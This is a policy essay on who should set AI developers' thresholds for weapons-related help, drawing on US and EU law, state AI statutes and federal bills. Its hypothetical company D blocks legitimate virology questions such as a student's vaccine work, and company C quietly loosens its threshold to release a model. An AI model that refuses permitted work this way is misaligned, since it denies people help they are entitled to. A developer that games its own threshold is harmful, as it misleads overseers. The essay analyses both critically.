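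Privacy policies show how a state can enforce a firm's own promises. No American official approves a company's privacy policy before it is published, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken promise as deception. In 2014 Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had told users their messages would disappear, even though recipients could easily keep them. The FTC did not decide how long messages should last, and a company that had never promised to delete them would not have faced that charge.

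Under Ireland's Consumer Protection Act 2007, as Scott describes it, the regulator can also secure a business's written undertaking to comply before resorting to prohibition orders or prosecution. This comes closer to adoption, because the regulator can presumably reject an undertaking that is too weak.

A government that adopts a private rule takes responsibility for what the rule says. If it delegates rule-making, it is responsible for choosing the rule-maker and setting the limits of its authority. If it only legally enforces a firm's promise to follow its own rule, it endorses neither the rule nor the firm's right to make it.

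### How courts police private rulemaking

American courts have developed a private nondelegation doctrine, which forbids the federal government from giving private parties unsupervised governmental power. The doctrine goes back to *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), which the Congressional Research Service describes in *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026). Congress had based minimum wages and maximum hours for coal miners on agreements between the largest producers and the mine workers. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the large producers were not disinterested officials and could impose rules on smaller competitors. The case concerned delegation without effective public control. It is not easy to reconcile with the railway decision, but one difference is that a coupling height affects all railways in much the same way, while a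 wage that suits a large mine could ruin a small one.

Four years later the Court upheld a revised coal law. Boards of producers could now propose minimum prices, but a federal commission reviewed the proposals and could approve, reject or change them.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) also concerned adoption. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telephone companies pay into a fund that helps make service available and affordable nationwide. A private non-profit company estimates the fund's costs and reports the telephone companies' expected revenues. The FCC can revise these figures, and it alone sets the rate the companies pay. The Court upheld the scheme six to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, and treated the private company's work as non-binding advice.

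Challengers had complained that the FCC merely rubber-stamped that advice. The Court replied that it was enough that the advice could not take effect without the agency's approval, however readily the agency gave it. An agency could meet this low standard by approving every weapons threshold without reading it, but its approval would give the public no better reason to accept the thresholds.

Courts disagree about private enforcement. Congress authorised a private Horseracing Authority to propose national rules for the sport, subject to the FTC's oversight, and to enforce them through investigations, fines and lawsuits. In December 2025 the Sixth Circuit appeals court rejected a challenge to the whole law in *State of Oklahoma v. United States*, because the FTC had enough control over the Authority. The Fifth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about enforcement in June 2026, because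 the FTC could overturn a penalty only at the end of the process. Petitions from both cases were before the Supreme Court in September. Berry (2026) goes further in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, arguing that the Authority's directors must be appointed in the same way as federal officers. California's and New York's AI laws avoid this dispute because only each state's Attorney General can seek penalties.

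The leading European case on delegating public powers is *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies run a levy on scrap metal. An Italian steel company refused to pay, and the Court of Justice annulled the demand. The court held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers under its supervision, but not a wide discretion that amounted to making policy. In 2014 the court applied this principle less strictly to a public agency, allowing the EU's securities regulator to ban certain trades in an emergency because legislators had set detailed conditions and courts could review the decision.

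None of these cases directly settles the status of a developer's weapons threshold. In the coal and scrap cases, private bodies decided what other companies had to do or pay, but a developer's threshold binds only the developer. In the telephone case, a public agency turned private advice into a public rule, but no agency has to do that for a developer's threshold. If a state only holds a developer to its published threshold, a court has no delegation of public power or agency decision to review. The American doctrine also limits the federal government, whereas the AI statutes come from states. But the constitutional guarantee of due process, on which *Carter Coal* partly rested, does bind states, and it would matter if a state made smaller companies follow a common threshold written by the largest developers.

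In these cases, small coal producers and the Italian steel company objected that private bodies had imposed burdens on them. People put at risk by a lenient weapons threshold would instead object that a private company had placed too light a burden on itself, and nondelegation doctrine gives them little help with that. Even if a developer's threshold survived every legal challenge, that would establish only that the arrangement was lawful, and Black points out that legal validity and legitimacy are not necessarily the same.

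### Four tests

Nobody can yet judge a weapons threshold by its results, so the best evidence of its legitimacy is how the developer set it and who can change it. The theories above overlap enough to suggest four tests.

1. **Authorisation.** Has a body that answers to the public decided that this company may set this threshold, and within what limits? Approval of a particular threshold counts for more than a general instruction to write one, and the legislature's silence counts for nothing.
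2. **Reasons given.** Has the company explained in public why it chose this level of help and this baseline, precisely enough for a critic to show that it was wrong? If some of the evidence has to stay secret, have independent reviewers seen it?
3. **Power to contest.** Can people outside the company challenge the threshold itself, as well as the company's compliance with it, and get an answer from someone other than the company? Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism, with its seat for a public-interest group, would meet this test in a strong form.
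4. **Power to revise.** Can a public body change the threshold, or make the company change it, when the evidence or the public's view of acceptable risk changes? The company's own freedom to revise it doesn't count, since the company can use that freedom to loosen the threshold as easily as to tighten it.

A threshold can pass each test to varying degrees. A company can do much by itself to meet the test of reasons, and can partly meet the test of contest by inviting outsiders to judge its choices. But it can't authorise itself, and even if it listens carefully to its critics, they can't revise the threshold unless the law gives that power to them or their representatives.

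## Whether these laws confer legitimacy or only ratify developers' choices

Supporters of the state laws can argue that legislators have authorised developers to set weapons thresholds, which a company can't do for itself. On this view, elected representatives defined the harm, left the technical detail to the people who understand it, gave the public ways to object, and kept the power to change the law. A threshold that a developer writes under those conditions would carry some of the legislature's authority. Critics answer that the legislatures took documents the companies had already written and attached penalties to them.

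### The case that the laws confer legitimacy

Supporters' best evidence is the definition of harm, because legislators wrote and voted on it. SB 315 had sponsors from both parties and passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Its chief sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said that Illinois could lead the nation by "setting clear expectations for transparency, accountability and public safety" (Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*).

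Those majorities may be less impressive than they look. Illinois lawmakers announced the bill on 13 May 2026, and the House passed it two weeks later. Lawmakers modelled it on the California and New York laws and, at the urging of industry lobbyists, hoped to create a "de facto" national standard, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Still, legislators can fully endorse a definition they borrowed from another state, and their votes count just as much. The bigger problem is that they voted on a definition that refers to 50 casualties and "expert-level assistance", but never on whether a model gives too much help when it turns a novice into a competent technician. Their votes legitimise a developer's threshold only if requiring a company to write one amounts to approving whatever it writes.

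Supporters can say that legislators were right to leave the threshold alone because developers know more. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley to advise the state. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which the state would draw on developers' knowledge of their own models and outsiders would check their claims. Senator Wiener then revised SB 53 to follow the recommendations more closely, according to *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025). Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, praising it for applying "trust but verify" through disclosure instead of "prescriptive technical mandates".

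The historical cases in the California Report fit awkwardly with this argument. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, then paid for campaigns to cast doubt on it. In both industries, the companies knew most about the danger and misled everyone else. Bommasani and colleagues don't accuse AI developers of doing the same, but they use these cases to argue that transparency is insufficient without independent verification. California then enacted a law that requires no audit and mostly trusts developers, with little verification, though Illinois has since added some.

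California also left developers some choices that were not technical. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. The legislature could have added a sentence requiring every developer to measure its models against that baseline. Legislators could have written it without knowing any virology, and it would have stopped company B from using a rival's chatbot as its only comparison.

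The claim that the public can contest developers' thresholds is better supported. Bommasani and colleagues often prefer publication to private reports because, they note, citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to spot a technology's harms. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework only because it could read the framework. A statute also makes it visible, and sometimes punishable, when a company cuts back its safety programme to compete. Anthropic gave this as a reason for supporting SB 53.

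Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* objects that SB 53 requires companies to describe their precautions but not to prove that they work. It adds that enforcement depends on a single Attorney General with hundreds of other priorities. Some of its evidence is weak. It points out that financial disclosure didn't prevent the crash of 2008, but nobody knows how much worse the crash would have been without disclosure. The complaint about proof is harder to answer, because a critic usually has to test a model to show that a threshold is too loose, and developers' terms of service often forbid safety research. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for a safe harbour to protect independent evaluators from bans and lawsuits. Bommasani and colleagues thought that one would add to the evidence on AI risk, but SB 53 doesn't contain one. Outsiders can therefore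 check whether a company's documents are consistent much more easily than whether its threshold is right.

Supporters also point out that legislators can revise the law. California's Department of Technology recommends updates every year, but only to the definitions of which models and companies the law covers. Tran describes this as a feedback loop, which overstates the department's role. Illinois requires a broader review. From 2029, its emergency management agency must report any updates it recommends to any part of the act. California also went from a veto to a statute in a year, so its legislature can act fairly quickly.

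However, Bommasani and colleagues warn in the California Report that early choices can become hard to reverse. Engineers designed the early internet for a small community of people who trusted one another, and its security flaws persisted long after experts had pointed them out. If developers, auditors and law firms in three states build their routines around company-written thresholds, a later legislature will find those thresholds harder to replace.

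A legislature can change the law on almost anything, so if its power to step in were enough to give a developer's threshold public authority, every unregulated business decision would have that authority too. A threshold would have it if a public body used that power, or at least reviewed the threshold and decided to leave it alone. Anthropic itself wanted SB 53 to go further here, with regulators able to update the rules as needed and developers giving more detail about their tests.

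### The case that they only ratify

Critics who say SB 53 only ratifies developers' choices can cite the law's own findings, in which the California Legislature wrote that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks. But in the same sentence, the legislature also found that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Tran gives the example of xAI, which had been criticized for opaque safety testing. OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against the bill, which suggests that it did more than endorse what they were already doing.

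Legislators often turn good private practice into law, and people rarely think less of the law for it. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, and the US federal government required belts in all new cars from 1968. In doing so, the government did more than ratify Volvo's choice.

The seat-belt comparison ultimately supports the critics. The federal rule required every manufacturer to fit a belt. A seat-belt law modeled on SB 53 would have required each manufacturer to publish its approach to restraining passengers, and a manufacturer could have chosen a padded dashboard instead. The lobbying against the act isn't evidence that it changed any developer's threshold either, since opponents complained about duplicate reports and slower innovation.

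Critics also claim that no American authority can reject a threshold, but New York complicates this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the state's Department of Financial Services may make rules "as needed" to implement the RAISE Act, a broad power that California gave to nobody. The department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade, and the firm thinks it may want a similar role in AI. But the legislature authorised rules that serve transparency, so the department would struggle to use them to reject a threshold.

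The federal government can also use export controls to stop a model, as it did in June 2026 when it cut off access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials can evidently intervene when they are worried enough, but export controls apply to particular models and do not make anyone responsible for deciding whether a developer's threshold is strict enough.

A developer may also loosen its threshold as long as it publishes a justification. Public agencies change their rules by publishing reasons too, but a federal agency normally has to publish a proposal first, take comments and answer the important ones, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency's reasoning is arbitrary. A developer can publish its justification after the change, and nobody has the power to reject it if it is honest but weak.

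The people exposed to the risk take no part in the decisions at any stage. Bommasani and colleagues observe that individuals can't meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society, whereas a driver gets much of the benefit of a seat belt by wearing one. A defender of the laws could say that the public rarely takes part in decisions about products and relies on elected officials instead. Any member of the public may also report a critical safety incident to the state.

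California's legislature did, however, give the public a role elsewhere in the same act. It provided for a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Three members must represent labour organisations, and another three must come from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The plan depends on funding that the legislature must approve separately, but the act formally gives public-interest advocates more say over the cluster than over any company's weapons threshold. The Illinois General Assembly wrote that nothing in its act lets private citizens sue over violations.

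On thresholds, then, the critics have the stronger argument. Even "ratify" may overstate what these laws do, since ratifying a document usually involves reading it first, and the legislatures may not have read the thresholds that developers set.

### How a company's own practice becomes the test of compliance

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman spent much of her career explaining how the law comes to treat companies' own practices as compliance. Her main example was the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbade employers to discriminate but didn't spell out how to comply. Employers responded with visible measures such as written policies, equal-opportunity offices and internal grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these to one another as protection against lawsuits, though the courts at first gave that claim little support.

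In later years, judges increasingly treated a grievance procedure as a sign that an employer was behaving fairly, often without asking whether the procedure worked. In 1998 the Supreme Court allowed employers to defend some harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the help offered. A complaints procedure became a standard part of that defence. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the meaning of the law had come from inside the organisations it was supposed to govern.

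Edelman and several colleagues tested the theory on 1,024 federal court opinions about employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred to employers' internal structures more often over time. They were more likely to defer when plaintiffs had little power, and when the legal claim required them to judge something they could not directly observe. Weapons thresholds meet both conditions, because the future victims of an attack are almost entirely unorganised and nobody can observe an attack that a safeguard prevented.

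Frontier AI has gone through Edelman's sequence quickly. Companies wrote frameworks, and within about two years California's legislature called them a best practice and required them. A developer must also describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so each company is judged partly by what most companies already do. Law firms now help clients prepare, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a developer might hold a trial audit before the compulsory one. When the compulsory audits begin, they will confirm that companies comply with "their own standards", as *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) puts it.

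The theory applies imperfectly to SB 53, which never prohibited the release of a dangerous model. Courts could weaken the Civil Rights Act's prohibition on discrimination by accepting paperwork in place of compliance, but SB 53 has less to weaken.

Edelman's process could do more damage in ordinary negligence law. California and Illinois both left other legal duties and remedies intact, so the victims of an attack could still sue a developer for carelessness. The developer's lawyers would tell the jury that the company had published a framework, followed it and passed an independent audit. The jury should ask whether the framework's threshold was reasonable, because under the usual American rule a company that has obeyed a statute can still be found negligent. But the judges Edelman studied were also free to look beyond the paperwork, and they did so less over time. No court has yet heard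 such a negligence case about a frontier model.

### A developer that stops counting novices

To compare the two arguments, suppose that in early 2028 company C has a framework under which a model reaches the biological threshold if it gives significant help to people with basic scientific training. Tests of its new model show that these people do far better with it than with a search engine. Experienced virologists gain almost nothing, because they already have the knowledge it could provide. On 1 March the company rewrites the threshold so that only significant help to experts counts. The new model no longer reaches the threshold, and on 2 March the company releases it without the filters that the old threshold would have triggered.

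In California, company C has until 31 March to publish the new framework and its justification. It might argue that novices who do well at a computer still tend to fail in a laboratory, which is roughly what the trial of 153 novices found with 2025 models. Its transparency report, due by 2 March, must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework. If it tested novices under the old version, it should probably report those results, although its lawyers might claim that only the new version matters.

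The Attorney General could argue that company C's threshold falls short of the act's requirements. The statutory definition covers expert-level assistance regardless of who receives it, and a novice who gets a specialist's guidance is the plainest example. The act requires thresholds for identifying models that could pose this risk, but company C's threshold now excludes novices, who would gain most from a model's help. The state would have a weaker complaint if the threshold were merely lenient. But the company has described its approach, which is what the act literally requires, and no court has decided whether it requires more.

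The state would have an easier case if company C had announced that its model posed no catastrophic risk, or had ignored its own published criteria for changing the framework. An employee who assesses these risks could also report the novice results to the Attorney General, who could pass the report on to the legislature or governor. But if the company has worded its statements carefully, the model stays on sale.

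Illinois would add an auditor with access to the unredacted test results. The auditor would check that company C published its change on time, followed its own procedure and then applied the new threshold. If so, the auditor has to report that the company substantially complied. The act does not prevent the auditor from adding that the change looks reckless. But the company pays for the audit and chooses the auditor each year, and the report may arrive months after the release. The state's emergency management agency could then suggest a change to the law in its first report, due by January 2029.

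Company C would have a harder time in the European Union if it had signed the code of practice. Signatories commit to a framework meant to keep systemic risks "acceptable" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). The company would have to give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the new version and explain by release day why the remaining risk was acceptable. It could not easily stop testing novices, because the weapons risk that every signatory assesses includes lower barriers to entry for malicious actors. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also calls for at least state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk, and the results for novices suggest that there is a risk.

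According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 92*, officials who doubted the explanation could evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. If the result were bad enough, the Commission could request safeguards or have the model withdrawn. This would probably happen after 2 March, and the Office has few people to do it. Company C might also restore its filters but keep its new threshold, since the Commission has no clear power to make it rewrite the tier. Restored filters would matter more to the public than the tier's wording. The company would still decide how to define dangerous help, although the Commission would have made the final decision about this model.

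Company C may be right. Better laboratory trials might show that novices fail with or without a model, in which case the old threshold was blocking useful answers for no benefit. California's law would then have worked well, because it made the company give reasons that others could examine. But the company would also have met its duty to publish reasons if those reasons had been bad.

### A developer that refuses too much

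Company D has the opposite fault. Its filters block almost all detailed questions about viruses, including those from a graduate student trying to improve an influenza vaccine.

Filters like this can look much better in a safety report than to users. Suppose users ask a model a million biology questions each week, and ten come from people who want a weapon. One filter stops nine of the ten and also blocks 2 per cent of the legitimate questions, or about 20,000. A stricter filter stops 9.5 on average and blocks 5 per cent, or about 50,000. By choosing the stricter one, company D stops one more dangerous question every two weeks and blocks another 60,000 legitimate ones in that time. That could be worthwhile if a single answer might lead to a massacre, and absurd if the answer is in a textbook. The company makes this choice, and none of the three states requires it to publish these figures.

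SB 53 requires a developer's transparency report to include a way for people such as the student to contact the company, along with the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on using it. The company doesn't have to reply. A refused question isn't a critical safety incident under the act. The act's ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and the framework, so it wouldn't apply if company D falsely claimed that its filters rarely affected researchers, though other consumer law might.

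If company D wrote the stricter line into its framework, it would have to publish a justification, just as company C did. This is almost the only way the state laws treat stricter and looser lines alike. An Illinois auditor would find no deviation if a company blocked more than it had promised to, unless it had also promised not to block legitimate work. Signatories of the European code also don't have to count the questions they refuse. The Commission can have safeguards added to a risky model or have the model restricted, but neither would help the student.

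This one-sidedness has a respectable defence. The student can complain or switch to another model, while someone an attacker might kill has no dealings with the company. Developers want to sell to biologists, so they already have a reason to avoid needless refusals. Legislators may sensibly focus on the danger that market incentives don't address.

The defence weakens when every capable model refuses the same questions, or when the people refused bring in little money, such as students on free accounts. Developers can exempt users they trust, but they also decide whom to trust, and a famous university will probably qualify more easily than a small hospital. California's legislature found that AI policy should balance the technology's benefits, including advances in medicine, against its "potential for material risks", but the enforceable duties it wrote address only the risks. If its thresholds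 have public authority, that authority comes from a process in which no one asked how they would harm people like the student.

### Agreement against the weapons themselves

One reply to the critics is that procedure matters less here than in most politics. People need fair procedures because they disagree, but almost everyone opposes chemical and biological weapons. More than 180 countries belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, and 193 to the Chemical Weapons Convention. On this view, no one could reasonably object that a company is imposing its private morality when it refuses to help someone poison a city.

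For the plainest requests, it hardly matters who sets the threshold for refusal. Any defensible threshold would rule out complete instructions for making a nerve agent, so that case doesn't need a public hearing.

But that agreement ends at roughly the point where thresholds have to be set. Everyone in the disputes over Companies C and D opposes biological weapons. Company C and its critics disagree about whether novices are dangerous, while Company D and the student disagree about how much medicine to give up for a little more safety. The answers depend partly on people's hopes and fears about AI, on which the public is divided. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 48 per cent said they were worried or pessimistic about generative AI, while 38 per cent were optimistic or excited.

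The treaties also make governments responsible for preventing these weapons. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, each member state must take the measures needed to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory. A 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires every state to adopt laws against groups or individuals who try to obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Governments can enlist companies to help, and often do. But the near-universal agreement is that states should prevent these weapons, so it gives a company less authority to decide how to prevent them than the reply assumes.

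### A law that promised only transparency

A defender of SB 53 might reject the whole debate, arguing that the act never claimed to make anyone's threshold legitimate and shouldn't be faulted for failing to do so. Its title is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. In the last of its findings, the California Legislature stated that it intended "to create more transparency", and added that safety would depend in part on developers taking due care.

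Legislators may also have had a constitutional reason to require little. Bommasani and colleagues note that American courts are more likely to uphold compulsory disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information than of subjective opinions. A government can also enforce a company's promise without endorsing it, as the Federal Trade Commission did with Snapchat.

This is a good answer to the charge that California approved developers' thresholds. But supporters who use it concede that the legislature gave the thresholds no public authority, so they can't also claim that the thresholds have that authority.

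Despite its title, the act also does more than inform. It makes a company liable for departing from its framework, which gives the threshold legal force. California's override of local rules and a similar clause in Illinois do nothing for transparency. There are good reasons to want one rule across a whole state, but these clauses exclude other elected bodies that could have judged a company's threshold, and the state legislatures didn't judge it themselves.

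People may also read more into compliance than the legislature intended. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it described its own policy and its rivals' similar approaches, then wrote that all covered models would now be "legally held to this standard". That was a fair description of a law that makes companies follow their own stated policies. But a customer who hears that a model complies with California's safety law could easily assume that state officials had reviewed how much help with a weapon it may give, which the law doesn't require them to do.

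## Ways to put public approval into the process

Company C could stop counting novices, and company D could refuse a student's questions, because no public body had to approve either choice. Lawmakers and academics have proposed several ways to change that. Officials could approve each model before release or define prohibited assistance themselves. The government could license private specialists to judge developers' thresholds, or ask ordinary people how much risk they would tolerate.

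### The federal bills of December 2026

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ over who decides what counts as dangerous.

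| Proposal | Who sets the safety standard | Who tests models | What the government could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The government | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models that seem unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Whoever approves models has to apply one | Independent verification organisations | Any advanced model without approval |
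| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal standard | Independent verification organisations | Dangerous models |

Only the SAFE AI Act clearly moves the decision from developers to the government. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, complained that at present "the companies write their own rules" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). If the government's standards covered weapons assistance, company B would have to meet them whatever baseline it had chosen. Braithwaite wanted less government control than this, since in his model the firm writes the first draft of the rules. The Act's main drawback is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

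Senator Adam Schiff, who proposed the MONITOR Act, argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that social media had shown what happens when Congress lets technology companies regulate themselves. His bill would have the government judge models rather than thresholds. An official who approves a model must have some idea of how much weapons help is too much, but need not write it down. The official might approve company B's model because its filters looked good enough, without questioning its odd choice of baseline. If the regulator published its reasons, its decisions could gradually form a public standard, much as court judgments do.

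The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, has since revised, would leave most decisions to developers. Each large developer would still choose its own risk thresholds. An Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks after inviting public comment, and could perhaps require everyone to use the same baseline. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their frameworks were adequate. Smaller companies would be audited only on whether they had followed their own frameworks, as in Illinois.

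A verifier would therefore have had the power to call a threshold too lax, which state officials cannot do. Government officials would not have had that power and could restrict a model only if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Their order would lapse after 45 or 90 days unless they made new findings, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

The July text required verifiers to assess whether a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Counting benefits is an improvement on the state laws, which barely account for the harm of refusing too much. But the test is crude. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year, its weapons risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, and a filter costing $10 million would halve that risk. The model would pass without the filter. A better test would be whether the benefit of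 each further safeguard outweighed its financial cost and the harm to people whose legitimate questions it blocked.

The July text also let the Under Secretary raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, so officials could not have used that power to cover the efficient Claude models that Kaplan described.

An earlier draft gave the government a larger role. In June, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, decide what counted as acceptable risk, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. By July, a general formula had replaced CAISI's judgment. The Foundation for American Innovation defended the later approach because it avoided "baking detailed technical standards into law". That is a good reason to keep test scores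 out of a statute, but it doesn't explain why a private verifier should decide how much danger the public accepts.

### Federal intervention without a licensing law

The federal government already restricts some models without any of these bills. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in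 effect formalise it.

In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information. So even if officials have defined prohibited weapons assistance, developers' critics can't read the definition.

An unpublished official judgment has two advantages in legitimacy over a published private one. It is better authorised, because the officials answer to an elected president and developers don't, and it is more open to revision, because a later government can change course. But the authorisation is weaker than it looks, because Congress wrote the export-control laws to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries, not to create a system for approving AI models.

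A company that publishes its threshold is more accountable for its reasons than the government is, because critics such as the Midas Project can hold the company to that threshold. Nobody outside the government can tell whether officials held Anthropic and OpenAI to the same standard, or whether they let a more dangerous model through. The decision is also hard to challenge, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of an agency's reasoning.

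In an emergency, it seems better to rely on officials' judgment, because they may hold classified evidence and a withdrawal of 19 days is easy to reverse. Secret judgment is hard to defend as a permanent way of deciding how much help is too much, because no one can correct a mistake they can't see. Officials could fix much of this without revealing anything useful to an attacker if they published the level of risk they tolerate and the number of models they have held back, but kept the tests secret. The July FRONTIER Act would have required every emergency order to include its basis and be sent to Congress. It would also have made these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophe.

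Meanwhile, the White House has continued to add requirements by issuing instructions. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### Whether federal law should override the states

For most of 2026, it looked likely that getting a federal law would mean giving up the state laws. The June draft would have suspended them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July FRONTIER Act barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as transparency and auditing, and its sponsors' summary named the California, New York and Illinois acts as the target. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would create a duty of care,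 allow the government to block models and override state laws.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it was harmful on balance because it would override state law. The privacy group EPIC argued that no president or agency could erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). By December the politics had shifted, and none of the three bills would override a stronger state law.

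There is a reasonable case for a single national definition of dangerous help, because a developer can't easily run the same model under 50 different ones. But this argument supports replacing state laws with a definition that has public approval, not overriding them and letting developers set the thresholds.

### A common line based on tolerable risk

A government could decide how much risk is tolerable and require every developer to stay below that level. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that companies derive their capability thresholds from an explicit level of risk, and say that regulators are ultimately the most appropriate people to set it.

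Britain's Health and Safety Executive has done something similar for industry. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treated the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency was above one in 5,000 a year. For an accident that kills exactly 50, that limit is 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01 expected deaths a year. Holding expected deaths constant, the limit for an attack that killed 1,000 people would be one in 100,000 a year. A government might choose a lower limit, since many people dread one disaster with 1,000 victims more than 1,000 accidents that each kill one person.

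Anterola and colleagues supply a method for connecting such a limit to a particular model. For each way of causing harm, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it succeeds

They calculate this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. They then adjust for how the company releases the model. Ordinary public access counts as 1. Access limited to vetted users counts as less, and a model that anyone can download and modify may count as more.

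They apply the same structure to biological weapons. As an invented example, suppose one group a year makes a serious attempt, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. The group must get through five stages and has a 20 per cent chance at each, so its overall chance is 0.2^5, or 0.032 per cent. That gives 0.32 expected deaths a year. If a model raises the chance at every stage to 25 per cent, expected deaths roughly triple to 0.98, so the model adds about 0.66. This is a reason not to dismiss the risk from a model that gives only modest help with any single task.

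The added risk in this example is 66 times the British figure. But nobody knows how many groups try. If the number were between one every ten years and ten a year, the model would add between 0.07 and 6.6 deaths. That whole range is above 0.01, so a regulator could reject public release without knowing how many groups try. But if releasing the model only to vetted users cut the added harm to a tenth, the range would run from 0.007 to 0.66. The 0.01 limit would then fall inside the range, and the regulator would need better evidence or a rule for deciding without it.

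Anterola and colleagues did not give a real figure for biological weapons because of gaps like this. Governments and developers each hold some of the missing knowledge, and a public body could bring it together more easily than a company, since companies can't demand classified files.

The government would have to make other choices that no calculation can settle. One is whether the limit applies to each model or to all models together, since twenty models that each add 0.01 expected deaths add 0.2 in total. Another is whether the British figure, which was meant for industrial sites in one country, suits models whose benefits and victims could both be worldwide. Both choices involve trading some people's safety for other people's convenience, and they are the ones a developer has least right to make alone. A common limit could still leave room for self-regulation, because Anterola and colleagues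 intend theirs as a minimum standard, and any company could set a stricter threshold.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, doubts that governments can develop good enough methods for regulating AI by themselves. Her proposals in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) include regulatory markets, an idea she and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the results it wants and license private regulators that can achieve them. Each developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods.

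Private regulators might also compete to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the rating agencies that graded their mortgage securities, and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked a grade. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government must oversee the private regulators and withdraw the licence of any that fails to do its job.

The July FRONTIER Act turned this into detailed rules. A verifier would have to show its independence from the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. It would lose its licence if models it had verified had inadequate safeguards, unless it had found the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers remained independent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill,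 took this as a sign that lawmakers had remembered the lessons from finance.

The threat to a verifier's licence works only if someone discovers its mistakes, and a lax weapons threshold can go unnoticed for years.

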